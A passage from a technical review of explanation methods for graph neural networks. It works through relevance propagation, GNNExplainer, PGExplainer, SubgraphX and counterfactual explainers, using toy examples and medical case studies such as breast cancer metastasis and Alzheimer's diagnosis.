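Schnake and colleagues give examples from language and chemistry. In a film review containing the words "didn't like", a model that looked at single words counted "like" as praise, whereas the graph network correctly read the two words together. In another review, the network wrongly treated the name Hugh Grant as evidence of a good review and Sandra Bullock as evidence of a bad one. A medical network could come to rely on a hospital's name or scanner type in the same way. In chemistry, Schnake and colleagues averaged explanations over 1,000 molecules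 and found that double and triple bonds added more to the predicted energy than single bonds did. This matches what chemists know about bond strength, and the network learned it without receiving bond types as input.

The method's main drawback is the number of walks. Even the toy graph has 7 walks for one layer, 17 for two and 41 for three, and the original GNN-LRP needs a separate pass through the network for each walk. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) shows how to compute the combined relevance of all walks inside a chosen subgraph without listing them. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives a way to find the highest-scoring walks without the search time growing exponentially with the number of layers. The search is exact for walks between single units and approximate for walks between nodes.

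### Excitation backpropagation

Excitation backpropagation passes a probability backwards instead of a score. Zhang, Lin and colleagues developed it for image networks in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), basing it on a model of human visual attention. A random walk starts at the output for "disease" and moves back one layer at a time to a randomly chosen input. The chance of choosing an input is proportional to its value times its weight if the weight is positive, and zero if the weight is negative. A node's attribution is the probability that the walk ends there.

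Pope and colleagues worked out the steps for a graph network that averages each feature over all nodes before classifying. The classifier gives feature k the probability

p(e(k)) = e(k) × ReLU(w(k)) / sum of e(j) × ReLU(w(j)) over all features j

where e(k) is the average of feature k and w(k) is its weight for the class in question. The pooling step divides this among the N nodes according to their values:

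p(F(k,n)) = p(e(k)) × F(k,n) / (N × e(k))

F(k,n) is feature k of node n. Each graph layer then takes two steps, because the network first combines neighbours and then applies its learned weights W. Going backwards, the weights come first:

p(G(k,n)) = sum over j of p(F′(j,n)) × G(k,n) × ReLU(W(k,j)) / sum over i of G(i,n) × ReLU(W(i,j))

G holds the combined neighbour values and F′ the layer's output. The last step returns the probability to the neighbours:

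p(F(k,n)) = sum over m of p(G(k,m)) × V(n,m) × F(k,n) / sum over i of V(i,m) × F(k,i)

V(n,m) is the strength of the link between nodes n and m. Pope and colleagues print a wrong index in the denominator of this equation, both in their main paper and in a companion paper on molecules, *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019), so code that follows the printed equation will produce probabilities that don't add up to 1. At the input, Pope and colleagues average the probabilities over each node's features.

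For patient 1, the readout passes 5/6 of the probability to A, nothing to B and 1/6 to C. Each node's only positive weight is on its own value, so the result is (0.83, 0, 0.17), which is the z+ result divided by 6. Both methods use only positive contributions to share out the starting amount. The only difference is that z+ starts from the score and this method starts from 1.

Values must not be negative, or the probabilities would make no sense. The method therefore doesn't work directly on measurements rescaled to an average of zero.

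Zhang and colleagues also noticed that maps for different classes can look alike. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "elephant" highlighted both animals. Their contrastive variant adds an artificial output for "not elephant" by reversing the signs of the last layer's weights. It subtracts the map for this output from the original map and sets negative results to zero.

Suppose 60% of the evidence for disease in a brain network traces back to region A and 40% to region C, while 70% of the evidence against it traces back to A and 30% to region B. The contrastive map subtracts the second set of percentages from the first and keeps only the regions where the result is positive. It therefore shows C but not A, even though A supplied most of the evidence for the disease.

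Pope and colleagues tested both versions on graphs of objects in photographs and on molecules, where one task was to predict which compounds can enter the brain. The experiments didn't involve patients, so they don't show how the method performs on clinical data.

### The cost of ignoring negative contributions

Excitation backpropagation and the z+ rule both give B an attribution of zero, although B lowers patient 1's score. If B's value rises from 1 to 1.9, the score falls from 6 to 4.2. The z+ map changes from (5, 0, 1) to (4.1, 0, 0.1), so A and C seem to have become less important, while B, the region that changed, stays at zero. A doctor weighing the evidence for and against a diagnosis would learn nothing about B from either map.

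A partial remedy is to give the network a separate output for "healthy" and explain that as well. A region that counts against disease may then appear as support for the "healthy" output. This doesn't help when the negative effect happens in an earlier layer, as it does here, where B reduces the h values of A and C.

Another problem is that the deeper the network, the less the map depends on the class it is meant to explain. Suppose that at every layer, each of two units passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. An explanation that starts with everything on the left unit becomes 60:40 after one layer, 52:48 after two and 50.4:49.6 after three. One that starts on the right becomes 49.6:50.4 after three layers, which is almost the same. Negative shares could keep the two explanations distinct, but these rules don't produce any.

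Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested several of these methods, including LRP and excitation backpropagation, and found that the maps did not depend on the learned weights of later layers. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) traces this insensitivity to a shared step that filters out negative values. According to the same paper, the maps are still reliable in a narrower sense, as a guide to which parts of an input affect the prediction when covered up. Graph networks usually have fewer layers than image networks, so the problem may be milder, and a user can check for it by comparing the maps for two opposite predictions.

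### Metastasis in breast cancer

Chereda, Bleckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining decisions of graph convolutional neural networks*, applied the z+ rule to find out which genes contributed to each prediction of whether a patient's breast cancer would spread. Individual explanations could matter a great deal here because breast cancers differ from patient to patient.

They combined ten public datasets of gene activity in tumours from 969 patients. Of these, 393 developed distant metastases within five years. The other 576 did not, and were followed for between five and ten years. They placed the measurements on a network of known protein interactions and kept its largest connected part, a graph of 6,888 genes that all patients share.

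Their graph network has two graph layers, whose filters reach genes up to seven links away, followed by two ordinary layers. To apply LRP, they rewrote each filter as a table of weights between every pair of genes and treated it as an ordinary layer. Each table has about 47 million entries, so this takes far more memory than making the prediction. They considered GNN-LRP unsuitable because their patients share one graph. But Schnake and colleagues used it on an image network with a fixed grid of pixels, so a shared graph doesn't rule it out. The number of walks seems a bigger obstacle, since filters that reach this far connect almost every gene to every other.

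In ten-fold cross-validation, which trains and tests the model on ten different splits of the data, the network classified 76.1% of patients correctly. Always predicting "no metastasis" would be right for 59%. A random forest, a standard method that did not use the protein network, reached 74.2%. The standard errors were 1.3 and 1.7 percentage points, so the graph network's lead is small and uncertain. The researchers adjusted the graph network's settings by hand on the same ten splits, which tends to make its accuracy look slightly better than it would be on new patients.

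The researchers made two checks before interpreting the cancer explanations. In the first, they trained the same kind of network to recognize handwritten digits, treating each pixel as a node. The network classified 99.0% of the digits correctly. LRP highlighted the strokes of the digits, much as it did for a conventional image network, based on a comparison by eye.

The second check used cells from the lining of blood vessels, half of them treated with TNF, a protein that triggers inflammation. The network distinguished treated from untreated samples with 96% accuracy. LRP selected 168 genes across eight test samples, four of which had received TNF. An earlier study had identified a group of genes whose activity rose most clearly with TNF, and the selected genes overlapped significantly with this group in five of the eight samples. However, 105 of the 168 genes appeared in all eight explanations,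 so much of each explanation was the same whatever the network predicted.

For the cancer explanations, the researchers retrained the network on 872 patients and explained its predictions for the other 97. For each patient, they kept only the 140 genes with the highest relevance, because larger networks were hard to display. They then removed genes with no link to the rest, which left a subnetwork of about 130 genes.

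| Gene | Selected in patients without metastasis (of 58) | Selected in patients with metastasis (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| EEF1A1 | 58 (100%) | 39 (100%) |
| VIM | 46 (79%) | 30 (77%) |
| FN1 | 43 (74%) | 22 (56%) |
| ESR1 | 28 (48%) | 10 (26%) |
| CFL1 | 7 (12%) | 7 (18%) |

Chereda and colleagues point out that all five genes have links to breast cancer. But the z+ rule multiplies weights by activity, and the researchers did not rescale each gene to its own average. They only subtracted the lowest value in the dataset to avoid negative inputs. A gene that is highly active in every patient can therefore receive relevance in every patient, even if it doesn't help tell them apart. This could explain why EEF1A1, which cells need to make proteins, appears in all 97 explanations.

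VIM shows why it isn't enough to know that a gene is in the subnetwork. It helps tumour cells move, yet the network's explanations include it about equally often in both groups. The researchers examined four patients whose outcomes the network had predicted correctly. VIM had high activity and relevance in the two whose cancer spread, and lower activity and relevance in the two whose cancer did not. This fits the biology, but the z+ rule partly guarantees it, since lower activity means a smaller contribution. The rule also could not show whether low VIM activity was the reason the network predicted that a cancer would not spread.

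The four subnetworks also contained genes that matched each patient's type of cancer. The estrogen receptor gene ESR1 appeared in the subnetworks of both patients with luminal A cancer, a type that usually responds to hormones. EGFR and SOX4, which researchers associate with the aggressive basal-like type, appeared in the subnetwork of a basal-like patient whose cancer spread within a year. The subnetwork of the other basal-like patient, who had no metastases for more than five years, included PCBP1 and HMGN2, which can slow cell growth. These matches make the explanations plausible, but the researchers had 130 genes per patient to choose from, and many genes have some published link to cancer.

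A broader analysis covered the 79 test patients whose outcomes the network predicted correctly. Their subnetworks tended to involve the same signalling pathways, but through different genes. In 18 of the 33 largest pathways, a typical pair of patients differed in at least a third of the genes selected from that pathway. This is the study's best evidence that the explanations are specific to each patient, because it doesn't depend on a few chosen cases.

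The links between genes in a patient's subnetwork need more cautious interpretation than the genes themselves. LRP scored only the genes, and the links come from the protein database. When the researchers shuffled the genes' positions in the network, accuracy on rescaled data did not change. They suggest that the filters reach so far across the network that exact positions may hardly matter. If so, a link still means that two genes' proteins are known to interact, but the prediction may not depend on that interaction.

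Chereda and colleagues also matched the subnetworks to drugs. For one patient with luminal A cancer, this led them to ESR1 and hormone treatment, which is already standard. For both basal-like patients, it led them to drugs against ERBB2 (HER2), although cancers of this type are usually HER2-negative. They treated high gene activity as if it were an activating mutation, and the data contained no information on mutations. They propose using such results to decide which genes to sequence, and acknowledge that nobody has yet confirmed the subnetworks in experiments.

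### Removing information in an Alzheimer's model

Tekkesinoglu and Pudas (2024), in *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, also describe their method as decomposition, but it passes nothing back through the layers. It removes a piece of information, runs the network again and records the change in the predicted probability:

effect of feature i = p(diagnosis | all features) − p(diagnosis | all features except i)

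A positive effect means that the feature supported the diagnosis. For patient 1's score, setting each region's value to zero in turn gives effects of 4 for A, −2 for B and 1 for C. This shows B's negative effect, but the three effects add up to 3 instead of 6, because removing one region also changes how much its neighbours stand out.

Their model uses a population graph of 2,212 records from people with normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. Each node has 13 features, including age, gender, test scores, brain measurements and biomarkers, and edges join people with similar memory, language and planning scores. The model classified 80% of the test records correctly. This figure is probably too high, because some people appear more than once and the researchers filled in missing values using data from others with the same diagnosis.

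The same calculation works for a whole group of features, such as all biomarkers, and for edges. To measure the influence of similar patients with Alzheimer's disease, the researchers gave every edge to those patients a strength of zero. The feature scores are harder to interpret for memory, language and planning. Deleting a person's memory score, for example, doesn't remove the edges it helped to create, so its effect may look smaller than it is.

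Eleven specialists then judged five cases that the model had classified correctly. In 71% of their responses, they agreed with both the prediction and the reasons. In 14% they accepted the prediction but not the reasons, and in 15% they rejected the prediction. One asked of an explanation, "It is MCI [mild cognitive impairment] because the gender is male?" Others objected to the weight given to age. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas note that people with mild impairment were younger on average in their data, which need not be true elsewhere. An explanation that highlights age may therefore accurately describe a model that has learned a quirk of its dataset. The researchers acknowledge that explanations of wrong predictions, which the specialists did not see, might have looked just as reasonable.

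## How does pruning the graph explain a prediction?

Tekkesinoglu and Pudas remove one piece of information at a time, which can miss parts of the input that matter only in combination. To find such combinations, pruning methods search for a small part of the graph from which the model still makes the same prediction, and present that part as the explanation.

The best-known pruning method is GNNExplainer, which Maurer and colleagues applied to their ECG model. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) designed it for any message-passing network. It needs gradients, so it would not work on a vendor's closed model.

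### How GNNExplainer finds a subgraph

The method starts with everything that can influence the prediction. For a patient in a population graph, that means all patients within L links. For a tissue sample, it means the whole graph. The aim is to find the subgraph S that has the highest mutual information with the prediction Y:

MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the model gives one class a probability of 1, and highest when all classes are equally likely. H(Y) is the same for every candidate subgraph, because the model is already trained. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising H(Y | S), the model's uncertainty when it receives only the subgraph.

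But low uncertainty does not guarantee the same prediction. In the toy model, patient 1 has a disease probability of 0.95. If we set all three regions to zero, the score falls to 0 and the probability to 0.05, so the model is just as certain of the opposite answer. Ying and colleagues avoid this in the version they optimise by replacing the entropy with −log P(predicted class | S), which is small only if the subgraph supports the original class.

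Trying every subgraph is out of the question for most graphs, since 30 edges already allow more than a billion. GNNExplainer instead learns a mask that multiplies each edge's strength by a weight w between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts these weights to reduce

loss = −log P(predicted class | masked graph) + λ₁ × sum of w + λ₂ × sum of H(w)

The first term preserves the prediction. The size penalty, λ₁ × sum of w, favours small explanations. The entropy penalty pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, because H(w) = −w log w − (1 − w) log(1 − w) is highest at 0.5. Ying and colleagues ran 100 to 300 rounds of optimisation for each explanation.

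GNNExplainer can learn a mask for the features at the same time. This mask has one weight for each kind of feature, shared by all nodes. In a tissue graph, it could show that a certain protein matters, but not in which cells. Simply multiplying each feature by its weight would cause the same problem as in LRP, because a value that is already zero would never change. Ying and colleagues therefore blend in a random value:

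masked value = z + (x − z) × f

Here x is the node's own value, z is a value drawn at random from those the feature takes in the graph, and f is the mask weight. When f = 0, a mutation coded 0 (absent) can become 1. If the prediction then changes, the optimisation keeps the feature.

Finally, the user turns the weights into a subgraph by dropping every edge whose weight is below a threshold. Ying and colleagues chose the size of the explanation in advance and set the threshold to match. For real data, they used a size of 10.

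### Steps without a guarantee

The soft mask is an approximation. In theory, each weight is the probability that an edge belongs to the explanation, and the method should average the loss over many random subgraphs, but it computes the loss only once, on a single graph with fractional edges. Patient 1's score is 6 with the edge A–B and 8 without it, so the average is 7 if the edge is present half the time. With the edge at half strength, the score is 6.5.

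Ying and colleagues justify this shortcut with Jensen's inequality, which requires the loss to be convex, and acknowledge that for neural networks it isn't. Even if the loss were convex, the inequality would make the shortcut a lower bound on the true average, not the upper bound they describe, so a small value would not guarantee that the true average is small. The shortcut is therefore supported only by their experience that the method often finds good explanations.

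A half-strength edge may also be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's response to it can be misleading. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* calls this the "introduced evidence" problem.

When either of two redundant edges would be enough for the prediction, a good explanation contains one or the other, but treating the edges as independent, with separate probabilities, cannot express that choice. Gradient descent may also stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. *NuGraph2 with Explainability* (2025), which applies GNNExplainer to a physics model, reports that the optimisation could not find satisfactory solutions and suggests that redundant edges may be the reason. Many medical graphs, such as dense brain networks, probably have redundant edges too.

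Removing an edge can mean deleting it from the graph or setting its message to zero. Suppose a node averages the values 4 and 2 from its neighbours and gets 3. Deleting the second edge changes the average to 4, because only one neighbour is left. Setting the second message to zero but still counting the neighbour changes it to 2. The version of GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric, a common software library, masks messages. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) compares this with masking the graph's structure and finds that the results differ.

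The threshold is also a free choice, and other explainers have their own rules for turning weights into a subgraph. *MPGE* (2026), a study of molecular classifiers, treats these differences as a confounding factor when comparing explainers.

### Two masks for patient 1

For patient 1, keeping only region A and setting B and C to zero leaves the score at 6, which is enough for the diagnosis. Keeping both A and C raises the score to 8, so a mask over nodes returns only A if the size penalty λ₁ is strong enough. If each region is either kept or removed entirely, λ₁ must be above about 0.04. With 0.005, the value Ying and colleagues used for subgraph size, the mask would return both A and C.

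The unchanged score is also partly a coincidence. In the full graph, A's h is 5 and C's is 1. When B is set to zero, the model has nothing to subtract from A, so A's h rises to 6. The explanation correctly points to the region that stands out but omits the comparison with its neighbour.

The score is 8 without edge A–B, 7 without B–C and 10 without both, so a mask over edges that is trained to raise the probability of disease discards both. The explanation then suggests that connections play no part, even though the model makes its comparison through them. Without these edges, a patient with the value 1 in every region would score 6 instead of 2 and receive the diagnosis.

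*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) proves the general rule for a one-layer network. If strengthening an edge lowers the score at every weight between 0 and 1, the best weight for that edge is 0. An edge that counts against the prediction then looks the same as one that makes no difference. To tell them apart, the paper suggests training a mask for the opposite class. For patient 1, a mask trained to support "no disease" keeps both edges, which shows that they count against the diagnosis.

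The tests that made GNNExplainer popular could not expose this weakness, because the patterns it had to find supported the correct label. In 2019, Ying and colleagues attached small patterns, such as five-node "houses", to artificial graphs and trained networks to recognise the nodes in them. GNNExplainer identified the patterns' edges 17.1% more accurately on average than gradient and attention baselines, and up to 43.0% more accurately on the hardest dataset. Ying and colleagues set the size of each explanation to the known size of the pattern, but a doctor would not know that size for a real patient.

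### Masking cells instead of edges

*Towards Explainable Graph Representations in Digital Pathology* (2020) adapts the method to breast tissue by learning one weight per cell in the graph, on the assumption that many cells add little to the diagnosis. As before, the loss favours keeping the prediction, keeping few cells, and pushing each weight towards 0 or 1.

*Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (2020) gives two reasons for masking cells rather than edges. A pathologist can examine a cell, whereas the edges come from a rule of thumb about which cells are neighbours. The evidence for a diagnosis may also lie in several separate places on the slide, so the explanation does not need to be a connected graph.

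A pathologist can check highlighted cells much more easily than highlighted lines between cells. But if the model relies on how cells are arranged, such as immune cells touching tumour cells, a node mask can highlight both kinds of cell without showing that their contact mattered.

### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer learns a new mask for every prediction. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) proposed PGExplainer, which trains one additional neural network to produce masks for all graphs. For each edge, this network receives the numbers the GNN computed for the two nodes it connects and returns a score ω. If the GNN's prediction concerns a single node, the network also receives that node's numbers. The probability that the edge belongs to the explanation is 1/(1 + e^(−ω)).

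During training, PGExplainer draws a random number ε between 0 and 1 for each edge and computes the weight

w = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω) / τ)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and τ, the temperature, controls how close the weights are to 0 or 1. Take ω = 2, which means a probability of 0.88, and τ = 0.5. A typical draw of ε = 0.5 gives a weight of 0.98, while an unusually low draw of 0.05 gives 0.13. Most draws therefore nearly keep or nearly remove the edge, which eases the problem of half-strength edges, and gradient descent still works because the formula is smooth.

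PGExplainer minimises the same prediction loss as GNNExplainer, but trains on many graphs at once. It can then produce an individual mask for each new patient without further optimisation. Luo and colleagues report that it produces explanations up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer. It also ranked the correct edges up to 24.7% better on artificial graphs and molecules with known patterns.

The method scores edges but not features. It also has the same problem with patient 1, because its loss rewards discarding any edge that lowers the predicted class's score. And because it uses one network for all patients, it may fit unusual patients badly, whose predictions may most need explaining.

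### SubgraphX

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score edges separately, then assemble a subgraph. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced SubgraphX, which instead scores whole connected subgraphs. It starts from the full graph and removes one node at a time until the remaining piece is small enough. If a removal splits the graph, it keeps the largest piece. SubgraphX repeats this many times using Monte Carlo tree search, which favours removals that led to high scores before but still tries others.

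The score is a Shapley value, which in game theory is a player's share of the team's winnings. SubgraphX treats the candidate subgraph as one player and each nearby node as another. It repeatedly sets a random selection of the other nodes to zero, measures how much the candidate adds to the prediction, and averages the results to get the score.

For patient 1, we can compute the values exactly. Region A adds 6 when B and C are both zero, 3 when only B is present, 6 when only C is present, and 4 when both are. Weighting these by how often each case occurs when the regions join in random order gives A a value of 4.83. The pair A and B, treated as one player, gets 4.5 because B lowers the total. A and C together would score higher, but SubgraphX does not evaluate that pair because no edge connects them. With a limit of two regions, it returns A.

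SubgraphX needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it would work on a closed model. Its results depend on what a value of zero means, as do those of gradient × input.

### What the methods cost

Yuan and colleagues timed the three methods on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each. They also measured fidelity, which here means how much the predicted probability fell when they removed the highlighted part.

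| Method | Work for each new prediction | Time per molecule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | One pass through a trained network | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 0.18 |
| GNNExplainer | A new optimisation | 16.2 s | 0.19 |
| SubgraphX | A search with 100 samples per candidate | 77.8 s | 0.55 |

After about 23 molecules, PGExplainer has saved as much time as its training took. SubgraphX is slow even with its shortcuts, but computing exact Shapley values would have taken more than ten hours per molecule. SubgraphX's higher fidelity is partly due to the choice of measure. SubgraphX gives high scores to subgraphs whose removal lowers the prediction, which is nearly what fidelity measures here, while GNNExplainer only checks that the part it keeps is enough to produce the prediction.

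*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports more recent timings on other data. GNNExplainer took roughly a hundred times as long to explain predictions about nodes as saliency or LRP, which make a single backward pass. GraphMask, which learns separately for each layer which edges can be removed without changing the prediction much, took about four times as long as GNNExplainer. Even a minute may be acceptable to a doctor with one patient, but a researcher with 10,000 patients would need nine days on one processor to run SubgraphX at 78 seconds each.

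### Predicting death in intensive care

*Explainable Graph Neural Networks in Intensive Care Unit Mortality Prediction* (Akal, 2025) used both GNNExplainer and a simplified SubgraphX on a population graph of 637 patients and 1,884 edges. The edges join patients of the same hospital who share diagnosis codes, with more weight for rare diagnoses. Each node has four features: age, length of stay in intensive care, and body weight at admission and at discharge. A two-layer GNN predicts whether the patient dies in hospital.

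The model reached an AUROC of 0.708 on 96 test patients and 0.475 on 96 validation patients. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only about 5% of patients died, so each set contains roughly five deaths, and the difference between the two scores may be mostly luck. The model also uses length of stay and discharge weight, which are known only when the stay ends, so doctors could not use it to anticipate a death.

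Akal explains the prediction for one patient, whose risk the model predicted to be 0.86. GNNExplainer ranked the patient's links to others, and removing about six of the most important neighbours was enough to lower the high-risk prediction. The simplified SubgraphX tested ten groups of neighbours. Removing a typical group changed the predicted probability by 0.001, but removing one of the groups changed it by at least 0.20. The most influential groups contained the same neighbours that GNNExplainer had ranked highly.

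Akal concludes that the model's reasoning is stable, selective and clinically plausible. The results support "selective", at least for this patient. Showing that it is stable would require similar tests on many patients, and no clinician judged the plausibility. The study also doesn't compare the six neighbours with six chosen at random, so it is unclear how special they are. In the wider graph, the results section places high-risk patients at the edge of the network, but the discussion places them near the centre. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would be of little use to doctors here, because the model may barely predict who dies.

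### The smallest change that flips a prediction

To find a counterfactual, Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, look for the fewest edges whose deletion changes the prediction for a node. Their method also learns a weight for each edge, starting with all edges in place, and minimises

loss = prediction loss + β × number of deleted edges

The prediction loss pushes the model away from its original answer and stops applying once the answer changes. In every round, the method deletes all edges with weights below 0.5 and runs the original model on the remaining graph. If the prediction flips, it saves the set of deleted edges, and at the end it returns the smallest set it saved. Deleting that set is therefore certain to flip the prediction, though a smaller set might also work.

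This method doesn't require users to choose the size of the explanation in advance. On artificial graphs with planted patterns, Lucic and colleagues found counterfactuals for most nodes by deleting fewer than three edges on average. At least 94% of the deleted edges belonged to the patterns. The computation required grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the number of nodes near the target.

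Deleting edges cannot always change a prediction. Every deletion raises patient 1's score, so none can remove the diagnosis. Adding an edge between A and C lowers the score to 4, which is still above the threshold of 3. Only changing the values, such as lowering A to 1.5, removes the diagnosis. But for a patient whose values are all 1, deleting either edge raises the score from 2 to 4 and produces a diagnosis. The method would return only one of these deletions, even though they are equally small.

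*A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) notes that methods limited to deletion can return only subgraphs of the input. According to *ATEX-CF* (2026), such methods still dominate, although newer ones, including its own, also add edges. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) changes node features as well. This matters in medicine because a changed blood value usually means more to a doctor than a deleted edge.

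### Counterfactuals from similar patients

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Graph Neural Networks in Patient Outcome Prediction*, Chaidos, Dimitriou and colleagues apply the idea to patient similarity networks, which are population graphs with edges based on clinical and molecular data. To explain a prediction, their method finds the most similar patient whom the model puts in the other class. It then copies that patient's feature values into the first patient's record one at a time until the prediction flips, and gives the copied features as the explanation.

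The order of copying matters because every feature copied before the flip counts, even if it wasn't necessary. The researchers tried three orders: by the size of the difference between the two patients, by a statistical test of each feature's link to the outcome, and by importance in a separately trained random forest.

They first tested the method on 300 simulated patients with 150 features, of which 15 distinguished the two classes. With the random forest order, 61% of the selected features were among the 15, compared with 57% for GNNExplainer. The order based on differences reached 12%, and two older counterfactual methods that ignore the graph reached about 10%, which is what picking features at random would give. The 61% therefore seems to come mainly from the random forest, which learned from the true classes and not from the GNN. The test shows that the method can find features related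 to the outcome, but not that the GNN relied on them.

The second test used gene activity, DNA methylation and microRNA data from 351 people, 182 of them with Alzheimer's disease. The GNN classified 71% of the test set correctly. Copying features in order of difference flipped the prediction in 92% of cases and changed about 86 of the 600 features on average. Copying them in the random forest order flipped it in 91% of cases and changed about 132. The older methods flipped every prediction but changed around 300 features.

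Chaidos and colleagues attribute the failures to the fixed edges, because a patient with new values still receives messages from the old neighbours. The fixed edges also affect the successful cases. They were derived from the patients' measurements, so a patient with 86 new values should probably have different neighbours. Chaidos and colleagues suggest changing edges and features together. Even then, no treatment could set 86 molecular measurements to chosen values, so the explanation describes the model's decision boundary, not a treatment plan. Most of the roughly 30 features that recurred across patients have published links to Alzheimer's disease, but the dataset's creators had already selected the 600 features as the most informative.

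### A critique from network pharmacology

*Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* (Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim, 2026) reviews explainers for models that predict how drugs act on networks of genes, proteins and diseases. It objects that GNNExplainer needs a new optimisation for every prediction, uses an arbitrary threshold, and has an objective that doesn't account for biological mechanism.

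The need for repeated optimisation matters more in drug repurposing than for a single patient's ECG. *Knowledge Graphs for drug repurposing* (Perdomo-Quinteiro and Belmonte-Hernández, 2024) lists one biomedical graph with 129,375 nodes and about 4 million edges, and another with 220 million edges. A few rounds of message passing through a well-connected gene can reach a large part of such a graph, and researchers may want to explain predictions for thousands of candidate drugs. PGExplainer avoids the repeated optimisation, but Allemailem and colleagues note that its trained network adds another approximation. SubgraphX is hard to apply to well-connected nodes because the number of possible subgraphs grows so quickly.

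Their objection about the threshold applies to medical graphs of any size. Counterfactual methods do not require choosing a size, but Allemailem and colleagues warn that without constraints these methods may favour edits that make no biological sense.

The lack of a biological mechanism is harder to judge. GNNExplainer may select an edge because the model relies on a heavily studied gene, even if that gene has nothing to do with the disease. Such an edge doesn't help someone looking for a drug target, but it is valuable to someone auditing the model, and an explainer that favoured plausible biology might hide it. A safer compromise is to constrain the form of the explanation but not its content. PaGE-Link, which Perdomo-Quinteiro and Belmonte-Hernández describe, adds a loss term that favours edges forming a path. The resulting chain from drug to gene to disease is easier to test in the laboratory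 than scattered edges, but it can still be biologically wrong.

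## Do different explainers give the same answer?

Different explainers give different answers for patient 1 in the toy model. Gradient × input gives region B an attribution of −2, Grad-CAM gives it 0, and an edge mask trained to preserve the diagnosis discards both of B's edges. All three results are correct because each method measures something different. With a real network, it is hard to tell whether two conflicting maps measure different things or one of them is wrong.

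### How much explainers disagree

Even closely related methods can disagree. Mahindran, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs' Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions*, trained graph networks to predict how strongly drugs bind to two families of proteins. They explained the predictions with gradient × input, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP, which averages integrated gradients over several random baselines. They compared the top-scoring half of each drug's atoms across methods. The overlap, measured as intersection over union (1 for identical selections, 0 for no shared atoms), was only about 0.16 for one protein family and 0.15 for the other.

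*B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), a benchmark built on chemical data, also found that similar methods can explain the same molecule very differently. Their scores are not on a common scale. For molecules that lack the pattern the network is meant to detect, one method gave every atom a score near zero and another gave every atom about 4.5, so no single cut-off for "important" works for both.

Explainers disagreed more in a study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, Ali (2026) trained a graph attention network on gene activity in the blood of 76 people, 39 of whom had ADHD. Ali ranked the genes by attention weight, by SHAP (an estimate of each gene's Shapley value) and by permutation importance (the loss of performance when one gene's values are shuffled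 between people). No gene was in the top 20 of all three lists, and the attention ranking correlated negatively with the other two.

The network's performance was not distinguishable from chance (p = 0.327), so the permutation scores may be mostly noise. But poor performance doesn't explain why SHAP and attention disagree, because SHAP measures how the network's output changes, whether or not that output is right.

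The same explainer can also give different answers when researchers retrain the network. *A comparative analysis of graph neural networks and classical machine learning* trained the same kind of network five times to predict whether a hospital bacterium resists carbapenem antibiotics, then ran GNNExplainer on the same ten genomes each time. On average, two of the top-50 gene lists shared about 24 genes, and 19 genes were in all five lists. GNNExplainer starts from random weights, so some of this variation may come from the explainer. The rest may reflect real differences in which genes the five networks relied on.

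### Molecules and scene graphs in 2019

Researchers have tried to find the best explainer by scoring several on the same predictions. The early comparison by Pope and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, because it includes neither LRP nor GNNExplainer. It covers three tasks on molecules and two on scene graphs, whose nodes are the objects in a photograph. One scene task was to distinguish indoor from outdoor photographs.

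Pope and colleagues used three measures:

- Fidelity is the fall in accuracy after hiding every node that scores above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Contrastivity compares the maps for the two classes. It is the number of nodes highlighted in only one map, divided by the number highlighted in at least one.
- Sparsity is the share of nodes that neither map highlights.

Suppose a molecule has ten atoms. The map for "toxic" highlights atoms 1 to 4, and the map for "not toxic" highlights atoms 3 to 6. Four of the six highlighted atoms are in only one map, so contrastivity is 67%. Four of the ten atoms are in neither, so sparsity is 40%.

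Averaged over the five tasks, the results were:

| Method | Fidelity | Contrastivity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.3% | 5% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.23 | 100% | 5% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.19 | 52% | 49% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.15 | 89% | 52% |

Some of the gradient's fidelity probably comes from highlighting almost everything. On molecules, its maps left out only about 0.2% of the atoms, so the fidelity test hid nearly the whole molecule. In the task of predicting which molecules block a certain enzyme, excitation backpropagation had the same fidelity as the gradient (0.38) while highlighting only about half the atoms.

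Grad-CAM's contrastivity also seems to result largely from how it works. In a network with two outputs, training pushes their weights in opposite directions, so a node that counts for one class usually counts against the other. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so such a node appears in only one class's map.

Pope and colleagues recommended Grad-CAM for moderate-sized graphs and contrastive excitation backpropagation for large graphs, where a short list matters more. They ruled out the gradient for explaining why a network chose one class over another.

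### Breast tissue in 2021

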